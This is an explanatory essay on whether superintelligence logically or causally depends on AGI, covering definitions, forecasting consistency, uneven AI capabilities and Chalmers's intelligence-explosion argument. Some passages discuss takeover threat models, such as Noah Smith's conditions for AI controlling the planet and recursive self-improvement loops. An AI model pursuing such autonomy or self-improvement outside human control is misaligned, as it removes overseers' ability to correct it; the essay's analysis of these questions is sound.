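# Does near-term superintelligence depend on AGI, and what is the evidence that either is close?

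## What the two terms mean and how the question arises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system far more capable than humans in virtually all domains. Superintelligence is more demanding, so one would expect anyone who thinks AGI is far off to think superintelligence is even further off. Yet people now talk about superintelligence arriving within a few years while they still disagree about whether AGI is near, distant or already here.

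Several examples date from November 2026 alone. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each increase. People do not usually negotiate limits on something they expect to be decades away, but such a proposal is evidence of what a company believes, or wants others to believe, rather than of what its systems can do.

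Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, set out the view behind such statements. On this view, AI systems will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. This feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. The argument does not use the term AGI.

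There is no such agreement about AGI itself. Keep the Future Human's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes some experts arguing that AGI is decades away and others that it already exists. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the two camps often defend their claims with overlapping evidence. If so, more evidence of the same kind will not settle the disagreement, because it is partly about what "AGI" means.

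### Two claims that AGI has already arrived

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made one such claim in an interview for the Big Technology podcast, which Kantrowitz (2025) introduced on 18 December 2025 in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes the passage. Altman regretted that "we never defined" AGI and proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by". He said, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," and described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which some people think AGI exists and others do not.

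This is a proposal about how to use a term. Altman named no test that a system had passed, so nobody can check the claim. He was more specific about the next step, superintelligence, which he proposed defining as a system that does a better job as President of the United States, head of a major company or scientist running a very large laboratory than any person, even one helped by AI.

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how far off an AI system was that could "essentially do your job", which Fridman defined as starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He reasoned that Fridman had not said how long the company had to last, so an AI agent would qualify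 if it built a simple app, sold it to a few billion people for 50 cents and then went out of business. Huang called this possible but did not say that it had happened. Within about two minutes he also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", so his answer to the first half of Fridman's definition, whether AI could do his own job, was no.

The following week, Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted the claim with recent research papers that say AGI has not been achieved. Neither executive's statement is strong evidence about AI. A more careful argument that human-level AI already exists is based on how many different tests current systems pass.

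### Where the definitions set the bar

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses humans in all intellectual activities, and argued that it could design even better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*). He defined superintelligence as any intellect well above humanity's in all practically relevant domains, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. Both men compared the machine directly with humans, and neither definition needs the concept of human-level AI as an intermediate step.

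The term "AGI" came later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. The word "general" distinguished systems that can handle a wide range of tasks and learn new ones from the narrow AI of the time, which did one clearly bounded task or a small set of them.

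A narrow system can still be very capable. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance and generality separately. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists, but does nothing else. It is a domain-specific superhuman system, meaning one that is far better than humans in one or a few domains and not elsewhere. The scheme's levels are given below with the examples that Morris and colleagues gave at the time, leaving out a zero level for tools without AI.

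| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT as of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None yet |
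| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None yet; this cell is ASI |

A system earns a level in the general column by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. Physical tasks do not count. "Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" best matched what most people had meant by the term, but they left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They guessed the share would be very high but below 100%.

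The placements in the right-hand column are now three years old, but the thresholds are still in use. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built on them in *From AGI to ASI*, a report on what might follow human-level AI. They define AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with Competent AGI. They set the threshold for superintelligence much higher than the earlier scheme did. A superintelligent system must outperform large groups of human experts, not just the best individual, on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo from superintelligence.

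Genewein and colleagues have in mind a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the date because humans become more capable as their tools improve, and with no limit on tools the experts could in principle build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. There is a wide range between this standard and the median human. A system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would fall within that range, and they have no separate name for it.

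Other writers place AGI elsewhere in that range. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues match to their Virtuoso level. Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single human can do. Someone who uses the term in this sense and denies that AGI is near may not disagree with someone who says that AI has reached the level of the median human.

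The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of humans. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. That figure would rule out AGI under a definition that includes physical work, but it is irrelevant under the DeepMind definitions. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one strong claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. One family, based on task performance, supported the claim, and three did not. The economic family was inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but it illustrates how the same facts can lead to opposite answers under different definitions.

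Some writers have dropped the term "AGI" but kept "superintelligence". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls AGI a vague goalpost, since an AI system might threaten national security and still not qualify because it cannot fold clothes. It keeps "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, take a similar approach in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the answer depends on what "general intelligence" means, and that their argument relies little on it. Superintelligence is in one respect an easier threshold to use, because once a system beats everyone at nearly everything, it no longer matters which humans and tasks were chosen for the comparison.

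### The uneven capability profile

The term "human level" is hard to apply to AI largely because current systems are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, an uneven profile often called "jagged". *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes how Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, repeatedly failed at a task that required it to propose chess endgame positions. The agent's programming ability was superhuman, and it had already loaded software libraries that could have checked whether its positions were valid, but it did not use them for that. A competent adult who kept failing would probably have stopped and tried another way. The paper attributes the failure to a lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Newer models may well no longer fail in this way.

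Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose to measure such profiles directly. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and record the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on nine and the 20th on the tenth would still have a significant weakness, and would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

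An average would hide that weakness, while a rule based only on the weakest faculty would hide the nine strengths. On the definitions above, progress towards AGI therefore depends largely on improving the weakest faculties. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks, since today's models already are. It is much less clear how far such a system would be from superintelligence.

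### What a claim that either is "near" has to state

A claim that AGI or superintelligence is near can be tested only if it includes a probability, a date and a threshold. The report that superintelligence "may" arrive next year includes a date, but "may" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% one. Altman came closer to a testable claim in September 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as telling the newspaper *Die Welt* that "in another couple of years" it would become "very plausible" for AI to make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". He said this would start to feel like superintelligence. His claim includes a rough date and a loose threshold, but "very plausible" is its only indication of probability.

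By December, Altman had also changed the threshold to a system better than any AI-assisted person at running a country, a company or a laboratory. A system could meet his September standard with a handful of remarkable results in mathematics and still fall well short of the December one, so anyone scoring his prediction first has to choose which standard to apply.

A complete claim would give, for example, a 30% chance that by the end of 2029 there will be a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. One outcome cannot refute a 30% forecast, but others can check the record of a forecaster who makes many of them. The threshold would still need a practical substitute, because nobody is going to test a system against tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology. Genewein and colleagues concede that measuring general intelligence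 above human level with any finite benchmark is an unsolved problem. Most of the existing evidence concerns lower thresholds, and anyone who uses it to support a claim about superintelligence has to explain why it applies to the higher one.

### Four ways superintelligence might depend on AGI

The meaning of "depend" determines whether a claim about superintelligence can hold without a claim about AGI. The word has at least four possible meanings here, and a person can accept that superintelligence depends on AGI in one sense but reject it in another.

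Superintelligence might depend on AGI by definition. If a superintelligent system must be far better than humans in virtually all domains, it seems that it must also match a typical human in most of them, and so count as AGI. Under a looser threshold, such as the one in Altman's remark about scientific discoveries, a superintelligent system would not necessarily be AGI.

Superintelligence might instead depend on AGI in the sense that AGI arrives first and superintelligence some time later. A definition cannot settle whether this is so, because a single system could cross both thresholds at once, or too close together for anyone to notice a gap. This is a real possibility because of the uneven profile of AI capabilities. If a system is far above human level at almost everything and falls short of AGI because of a few stubborn weaknesses, fixing them could take it well past the median human.

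A third possibility is causal dependence, in which developers need AGI to build superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues start from AGI and describe four routes to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But recursive self-improvement might not need a general system to start it. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats fully autonomous AI research as a capability to watch whether or not the system that has it qualifies as AGI, and predicts that superintelligence will emerge from such a loop.

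Finally, evidence about how close AGI is might also be evidence about how close superintelligence is. Suppose a new model still cannot learn an unfamiliar office job over several weeks as an ordinary employee would. Someone who thinks AGI has to come first should then expect superintelligence later too, but someone who expects automated AI research to produce superintelligence should do so only if the same weakness also makes the model worse at research.

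## Theory: does superintelligence by definition include AGI?

Under the most widely used definitions, every superintelligence is also an AGI. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Such an intellect would outperform a typical person at nearly everything, which is more than AGI requires. Erler and Müller's *AI as IA* (2025) concludes from Bostrom's 2014 definition that superintelligence, strictly understood, entails a form of AGI. The DeepMind definition, by Genewein and colleagues, makes superintelligence a kind of artificial general intelligence.

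However, the inference is sensitive to small changes of wording. According to Wilks (2019), Bostrom's preliminary definition, which Bostrom concedes is vague, requires superiority only across "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explains that the definition needs "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess. But "many" can be fewer than "most". A system that greatly outperformed the best humans in 30 domains out of 100, but was worse than a typical person in the other 70, would arguably satisfy this wording, but it would not be AGI.

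Superintelligence can also fail to include AGI if AGI is defined too demandingly. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance "at all tasks". If "all" includes physical tasks, a system that outthinks everyone but cannot do physical work, such as loading a dishwasher, could be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense without being AGI. Superintelligence does include AGI when AGI means typical human performance on most cognitive tasks and superintelligence means far more than human performance in virtually all domains.

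### What this implies for probabilities

If every superintelligence is an AGI, then every possible future that contains superintelligence by 2030 also contains AGI by 2030. Writing ASI for superintelligence, and using the same date throughout:

P(ASI) = P(AGI) × P(ASI given AGI) ≤ P(AGI)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2030, and thinks that if it does exist by then, there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will too. The forecaster's probability for superintelligence by 2030 has to be 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

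Now suppose another forecaster says 20% for AGI by 2030 and 30% for superintelligence by 2030. He contradicts himself, and anyone willing to bet with him can profit. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if AGI exists by 2030 and another pays $1 if superintelligence does. By his own figures, he should be willing to sell the AGI ticket for 20 cents and buy the superintelligence ticket for 30 cents. Someone who takes both trades is 10 cents ahead at once. She keeps the 10 cents if neither system arrives. She also keeps it if both do, because the dollar she collects on AGI covers the dollar she owes on superintelligence. If only AGI arrives, she makes $1.10.

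If superintelligence includes AGI by definition, a consistent forecaster must think AGI is at least as likely as superintelligence to arrive by any given date. Someone who gives superintelligence a 30% chance by 2030 must give AGI at least a 30% chance by then. The forecaster's median date for superintelligence, by which they think it has an even chance of arriving, also cannot be earlier than their median date for AGI.

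Giving superintelligence a higher probability than AGI is a contradiction only if both figures use the same date and the definition of superintelligence includes the definition of AGI. A forecaster who requires AGI, but not superintelligence, to be able to do housework can consistently give AGI 20% and superintelligence 30%. Two surveys that defined the terms differently can also report these figures without contradiction. For someone who thinks AGI already exists, P(AGI) is 100%, so the inequality P(superintelligence) ≤ P(AGI) places no limit on the probability of superintelligence.

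### Why inclusion does not imply a long interval

It is tempting to picture AGI as a machine level with humans at everything, and superintelligence as a second project of similar size that begins once the first is complete. The uneven capability profile of current systems makes this picture misleading. Consider an imaginary system with five abilities, scored so that a typical human gets 100 on each:

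| Ability | Score before AGI | Score when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 400 | 400 |
| Programming | 350 | 350 |
| Recall of facts | 500 | 500 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job | 60 | 100 |
| Noticing its own mistakes | 80 | 100 |

Each ability stands for a large family of tasks, so in this example the system counts as AGI only when it reaches 100 on all five. By then, it is already far above human level on three of them. It is not yet a superintelligence, because it is only average at learning jobs and noticing mistakes, but its developers have only those two abilities left to raise. Genewein and colleagues expect this situation when they say that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks.

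How long the last step takes depends on why those two abilities lagged. If the system only lacked a good way to retain what it learned, its other advantages would apply to learning once it had one. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI system together with its memories, so if one copy learned an unfamiliar job, every copy could have the skill. They also estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (roughly 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down). If that continued, a developer could run perhaps ten times as many copies a year after the first AGI. They leave open whether more copies would together outperform large groups of experts, and on which kinds of problem.

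AI may instead hit a ceiling near human level in some abilities. In his 2026 essay "Superintelligence is already here, today", which Asia Times republished, the blogger Noah Smith sees a "nonzero chance" that AI never gets much better than humans at things like judgement, intuition and drawing patterns from sparse data, because humans may already be close to the theoretical maximum. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. In the table, the last two scores would then stop at around 110. AGI would arrive, but superintelligence in Bostrom's sense might never follow. Smith's evidence is thin, though. He mainly cites his impression that chatbots improved greatly at mathematics, coding and forecasting over a year without seeming much more intelligent in conversation.

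It may also be hard to tell when the interval begins. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compare AGI with human-level chess. Computers didn't reach that level on any exact day, but they had passed it by the time they could crush the world champion. A standard for AGI that allowed no weaknesses could remove the interval altogether. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI despite many flaws. They thought that fixing every flaw, including those that people often share, would mean building a superintelligence.

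### Usages under which the dependence fails

Some people use "superintelligence" for things that need not be AGI. According to Erler and Müller, Bostrom allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass humans in one cognitive domain and are useless outside it. Their examples are the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi. Such systems can be built without AGI, since Deep Blue won its match in 1997.

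Whether superintelligence can exist without AGI is less clear when the domain is broad. Erler and Müller discuss a proposed AI adviser that would reason about moral questions better than any human expert. They say it need not be AGI, but they doubt that advice about money, careers or health requires more complex reasoning than sound moral advice does, so developers who could build the moral adviser could probably build the others too. They mention a conjecture that AGI would follow soon after such systems. A system that can advise well on any moral problem has to understand a good deal about medicine, business and family life, so it is hard to see how it could stay narrow like a chess engine.

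Microsoft has adopted the domain-specific sense as a goal. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a research team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", by which he means very advanced systems that work on particular problems, tend to be domain-specific and have limited autonomy. He rejects "narratives about a race to AGI". Fortune (2025) described the wording as a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. Suleyman prefers narrower systems because he thinks they would be easier to contain and to align with human interests.

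His main example is medical. *The New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes a very difficult diagnostic puzzle based on a patient's symptoms. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of these cases, while doctors solved about 20% at most and needed many more expensive tests. This is good evidence of superhuman performance on hard written cases, but it is not evidence about most mental work, or even most of what doctors do. Suleyman also describes the "medical superintelligence" he expects within a few years as having "expert level performance" across diagnostics, which ordinarily means as good as a specialist rather than far better.

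He is also inconsistent about how narrow superintelligence would be. Another of his three applications is an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, act and be productive. Doing this well would require much of AGI's breadth. The same essay also gives the usual definition, on which superintelligence goes far beyond AGI. Readers therefore cannot tell from the phrase "working towards superintelligence" alone whether Microsoft would have to reach AGI first.

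### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose dropping the idea of generality. They argue that AGI is a flawed goal because humans, the usual model of generality, are not general. Evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, not by any objective standard, because ordinary computers play far better.

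Their alternative is a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills rather than by the skills it already has.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, supported by Elon Musk, objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis considers the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people always have limited time and memory, and that within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

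Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about this, it has little effect on whether superintelligence depends on AGI. Most people define AGI as a system that matches typical humans, not one that handles every possible problem. A system that could quickly learn to beat humans at anything humans do would count as AGI once it had learned enough. If it learned by producing a separate specialist for each task, one could argue about whether to judge the specialists or the learner that produced them, but the learner would be very general. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to one by the AI researcher François Chollet, and that one of their main objections is to his calling such a system "general".

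Their case for specialization has a similar limitation. They argue that with limited resources, a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably be worse at predicting protein structures than one that does nothing else. That is plausible, although they note that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a common structure. But a superintelligent system has to outperform humans, not the best possible specialist machine. A general system could predict protein structures less accurately than AlphaFold and still do better than any biologist.

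### Noah Smith's claim that superintelligence is here

Smith argues that current AI is already superintelligent because it combines roughly human-level language and reasoning with the speed and memory that computers have had for decades. It can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, which no human can do. He accepts that AI is still worse than people at some things, but says people are also worse than animals at some things. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and his rabbit is better at telling sounds apart, yet nobody concludes that humans are not truly intelligent.

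Smith also says that most discussion of AGI is about when AI will surpass humans at everything, and he points to forecasters who still expect AGI in the future. So in his view, superintelligence is already here and AGI is not. These claims are consistent because he sets a lower threshold for superintelligence than for AGI, though the threshold for superintelligence is usually higher.

### Routes that do not involve AI

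Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of. He mentions digital computers, networks of computers and "cultured cortical tissue" (brain tissue grown in a laboratory). A superintelligence made of such tissue would be general but not artificial in the usual sense, so it would not need AGI. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because he does not regard them as intellects. They can do things no individual can, but they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

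Brain emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce what a brain does. Although it is often listed among the alternatives to AI, an emulation of an ordinary person would be AGI as soon as it worked, because it would run on a computer and match a typical human on most cognitive tasks. Bostrom accordingly treats brain simulation as a route to human-equivalent AI, with superintelligence coming afterwards.

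He estimated that simulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower figure came from scaling up what was known about the retina, and the higher one from counting neurons, connections and signals. He expected supercomputers to reach the higher figure between 2015 and 2024. They have, but nobody has emulated a human brain, which suggests that computing power was not the main obstacle. Altman and others who now predict superintelligence within a few years are talking about AI, so the non-AI routes are an exception in principle that makes little difference to near-term forecasts.

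### Do these usages change the subject?

A reader of Smith's blog, Noahpinion, objected that he "muddies the water" by using "superintelligence" for an uneven system that does much worse than humans at many tasks requiring common sense. The reader wrote that in the main discussions of the subject, the word normally means a general intelligence more powerful than the human kind. Another commenter called Smith's usage rhetorically fun but strategically risky, since it invites an argument about words when the important questions concern autonomy and self-improvement. Altman has made a similar distinction. Jabberwocking's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near* quotes him as saying that OpenAI is turning towards "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which implies looser senses.

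Smith already replies in his essay that AI does not need to be better than humans at every cognitive task to control the planet, just as humans did not need better working memory than chimpanzees. Chess engines show on a small scale that a system can have weaknesses any good player would notice and still win almost every game. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position that a human can easily see is a draw, because White's extra pieces have nothing useful to do. The engine Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until someone plays out the moves. Engines still beat grandmasters, and in November 2020 one beat Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down.

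This reply is right that overall success does not require superiority at every part of a task, but it separates superintelligence from AGI less than Smith's title suggests. Smith says that to take control of Earth, AI would need permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the whole chain that produces AI. He does not think current systems have these. An AI system that had long-term memory, worked indefinitely without supervision, and could run the entire AI industry would have overcome many of the weaknesses that lead people to deny that AGI exists. So even on Smith's account, the most dramatic consequences depend on something much closer to AGI than the systems he calls superintelligent today.

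The looser usage also makes the arrival of superintelligence less significant. In a later Noahpinion post, Smith quotes Clifford Sosin as writing that superintelligence has arrived and that most people probably did not notice, "because it turned out to be kind of incremental". That description would not fit a system that outperformed large groups of experts at virtually everything. Smith and Microsoft can use the word as they like if they explain it, but it would be a mistake to present evidence of superintelligence in the looser sense, such as a score on diagnostic puzzles, as evidence that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is near.

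### Is AGI too vague to be a premise?

Someone might accept all this and still object that "superintelligence requires AGI" means little if nobody can say what AGI is. Majumdar (2026) formalizes this objection in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until one specifies a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. A simple measure of the system's generality is then its average performance across the tasks, weighted by how often each kind comes up.

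Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of short research tasks and 20% of tasks that require weeks of learning, and that AGI requires an overall success rate of 80%. If nine tasks in ten are short, the system scores 87.5% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20) and qualifies. If the two kinds are equally common, the same system scores 57.5% and falls short. Majumdar adds that a "human-level" standard does not solve the problem, because people differ greatly and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them.

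He is right that an AGI claim without these details is unclear. But the same objection applies to superintelligence, which also involves a comparison with humans over some range of tasks. The objection is therefore no reason to discuss superintelligence instead of AGI. Superintelligence is only less sensitive to the choice of tasks, because a system that succeeds at virtually everything scores well on almost any mixture of them.

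The probability argument also holds when the definition of AGI is vague. Suppose a forecaster gives three definitions different chances of being met by 2030: 90% for the level of a typical human, 60% for the level of a skilled professional, and 40% for the level of top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence in the DeepMind sense would meet all three. So whichever definition is the "real" AGI, the forecaster's probability for superintelligence by 2030 cannot exceed 40%, the figure for the strictest definition.

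Yudkowsky and Soares usually avoid "AGI" because "human-level intelligence" could reasonably mean several things. In mid-2025 they placed the world roughly halfway between a time when AIs were clearly dumber than humans and a time when which is smarter depends on the task. They define "superhuman AI" as AI that has whatever "spark of generality" separates humans from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems, even if top humans still win at a few tasks. They define superintelligent AI as superhuman AI that outstrips human intelligence so vastly that no individual or group can compete with it in any practically important domain. Both definitions include generality, so the AI they predict would still count as AGI in most senses of the term.

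Intelligence may not be a single thing. The Noahpinion reader who criticised Smith also thinks that the standard ideas of AGI and superintelligence rest on the false assumption that, for some class of problems, solving one is enough to solve them all. If he is right, progress in mathematics need not bring progress in managing people, and developers may have to overcome the remaining weaknesses one at a time. This would not change whether superintelligence logically depends on AGI, but it would make both harder to reach and could lengthen the interval between them.

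### Which doubts about AGI carry over

If superintelligence includes AGI, anything that makes AGI impossible makes superintelligence impossible too. The current approach, in which developers train large neural networks on huge datasets and then add further training and tools, may be unable to produce AGI, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues take seriously. They note that learning continually over long periods and reasoning reliably are still large open problems, though many researchers are trying to solve them within the current approach. Evidence that these efforts will fail would also count against near-term superintelligence. It would not rule out superintelligence later, because researchers might find another approach, perhaps with help from AI systems that are not themselves AGI.

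A doubt of this kind need not reduce both probabilities by the same proportion. Suppose the forecaster who gave AGI 40% and superintelligence 20% becomes convinced that AI will take longer to learn unfamiliar jobs, and lowers the probability of AGI by 2030 to 20%. If nothing else changes, the probability of superintelligence falls to 10%. But the system's other abilities may keep improving while developers work on this one, leaving less to improve between AGI and superintelligence. If the forecaster therefore raises the probability of superintelligence given AGI from 50% to 70%, the overall probability of superintelligence falls only to 14%, though it still cannot exceed the 20% given to AGI.

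Other doubts about AGI concern requirements that do not apply to superintelligence. Robots' poor record at household tasks, for example, has little bearing on a superintelligence defined by cognitive ability. Some people deny that a machine could be truly intelligent without subjective experience, however well it performed. Bostrom's definition explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, so this objection does not make superintelligence in his sense less likely.

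A lack of experience would matter if it limited what AI could do. Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher, has argued that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts without an agent that experiences the physical world. Genewein and colleagues discuss the resulting "abstraction barrier" as a possible obstacle between AGI and superintelligence. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation.

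In 2025, Hassabis suggested testing whether an AI system could produce general relativity from the information Einstein had. He said the answer was clearly no at the time. A typical human would not arrive at general relativity either, so failing this test is a reason to doubt superintelligence but hardly a reason to doubt AGI.

AI has since produced major results in mathematics, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. These results rule out any version of the barrier in which AI can only repeat what humans already know. Genewein and colleagues say that proofs of new theorems can be seen as mostly exploration within frameworks that humans supplied, so the results do not settle whether AI can invent a new framework of concepts. Genewein and colleagues also allow that the barrier might hold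 each individual system at about the level of AGI while large groups of such systems go far beyond that level.

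## Theory: could superhuman research systems or groups of narrow systems come first?

A superintelligence would count as AGI under most definitions, but developers might go straight from systems that nobody regards as general to one that far outperforms people at nearly everything. How realistic this is depends on which abilities it takes to build better AI.

### The standard sequence

Good (1965) made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if people designed the first such machine, a better designer can produce an even better one, which can do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

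Good defines his ultraintelligent machine as general, but his argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on its ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed everyone at machine design but was poor at other tasks, such as writing poetry, could start the same process.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the argument into explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

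1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. Once it exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So superintelligence will exist before too long.

Each step assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers used "before long" loosely to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps.

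He gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on developers reaching human level with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain simulation does not obviously qualify, since a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain still has ordinary intelligence.

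The third premise applies Good's reasoning to every generation. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

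### A loop that starts below human level

The numbered argument passes through human-level AI, but Chalmers points out that a system with much lower overall intelligence could start the process if it could improve itself or design better successors. He adds that humans are the clearest example of anything with this capacity, and that it is not obvious that a less intelligent system could have it.

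He also gives a version of the argument that does not mention general intelligence. It assumes that some ability, perhaps programming, amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at building systems with even more. It also assumes that this ability is linked to the abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The link can be weak, as long as a large enough gain in programming eventually brings some gain in reasoning.

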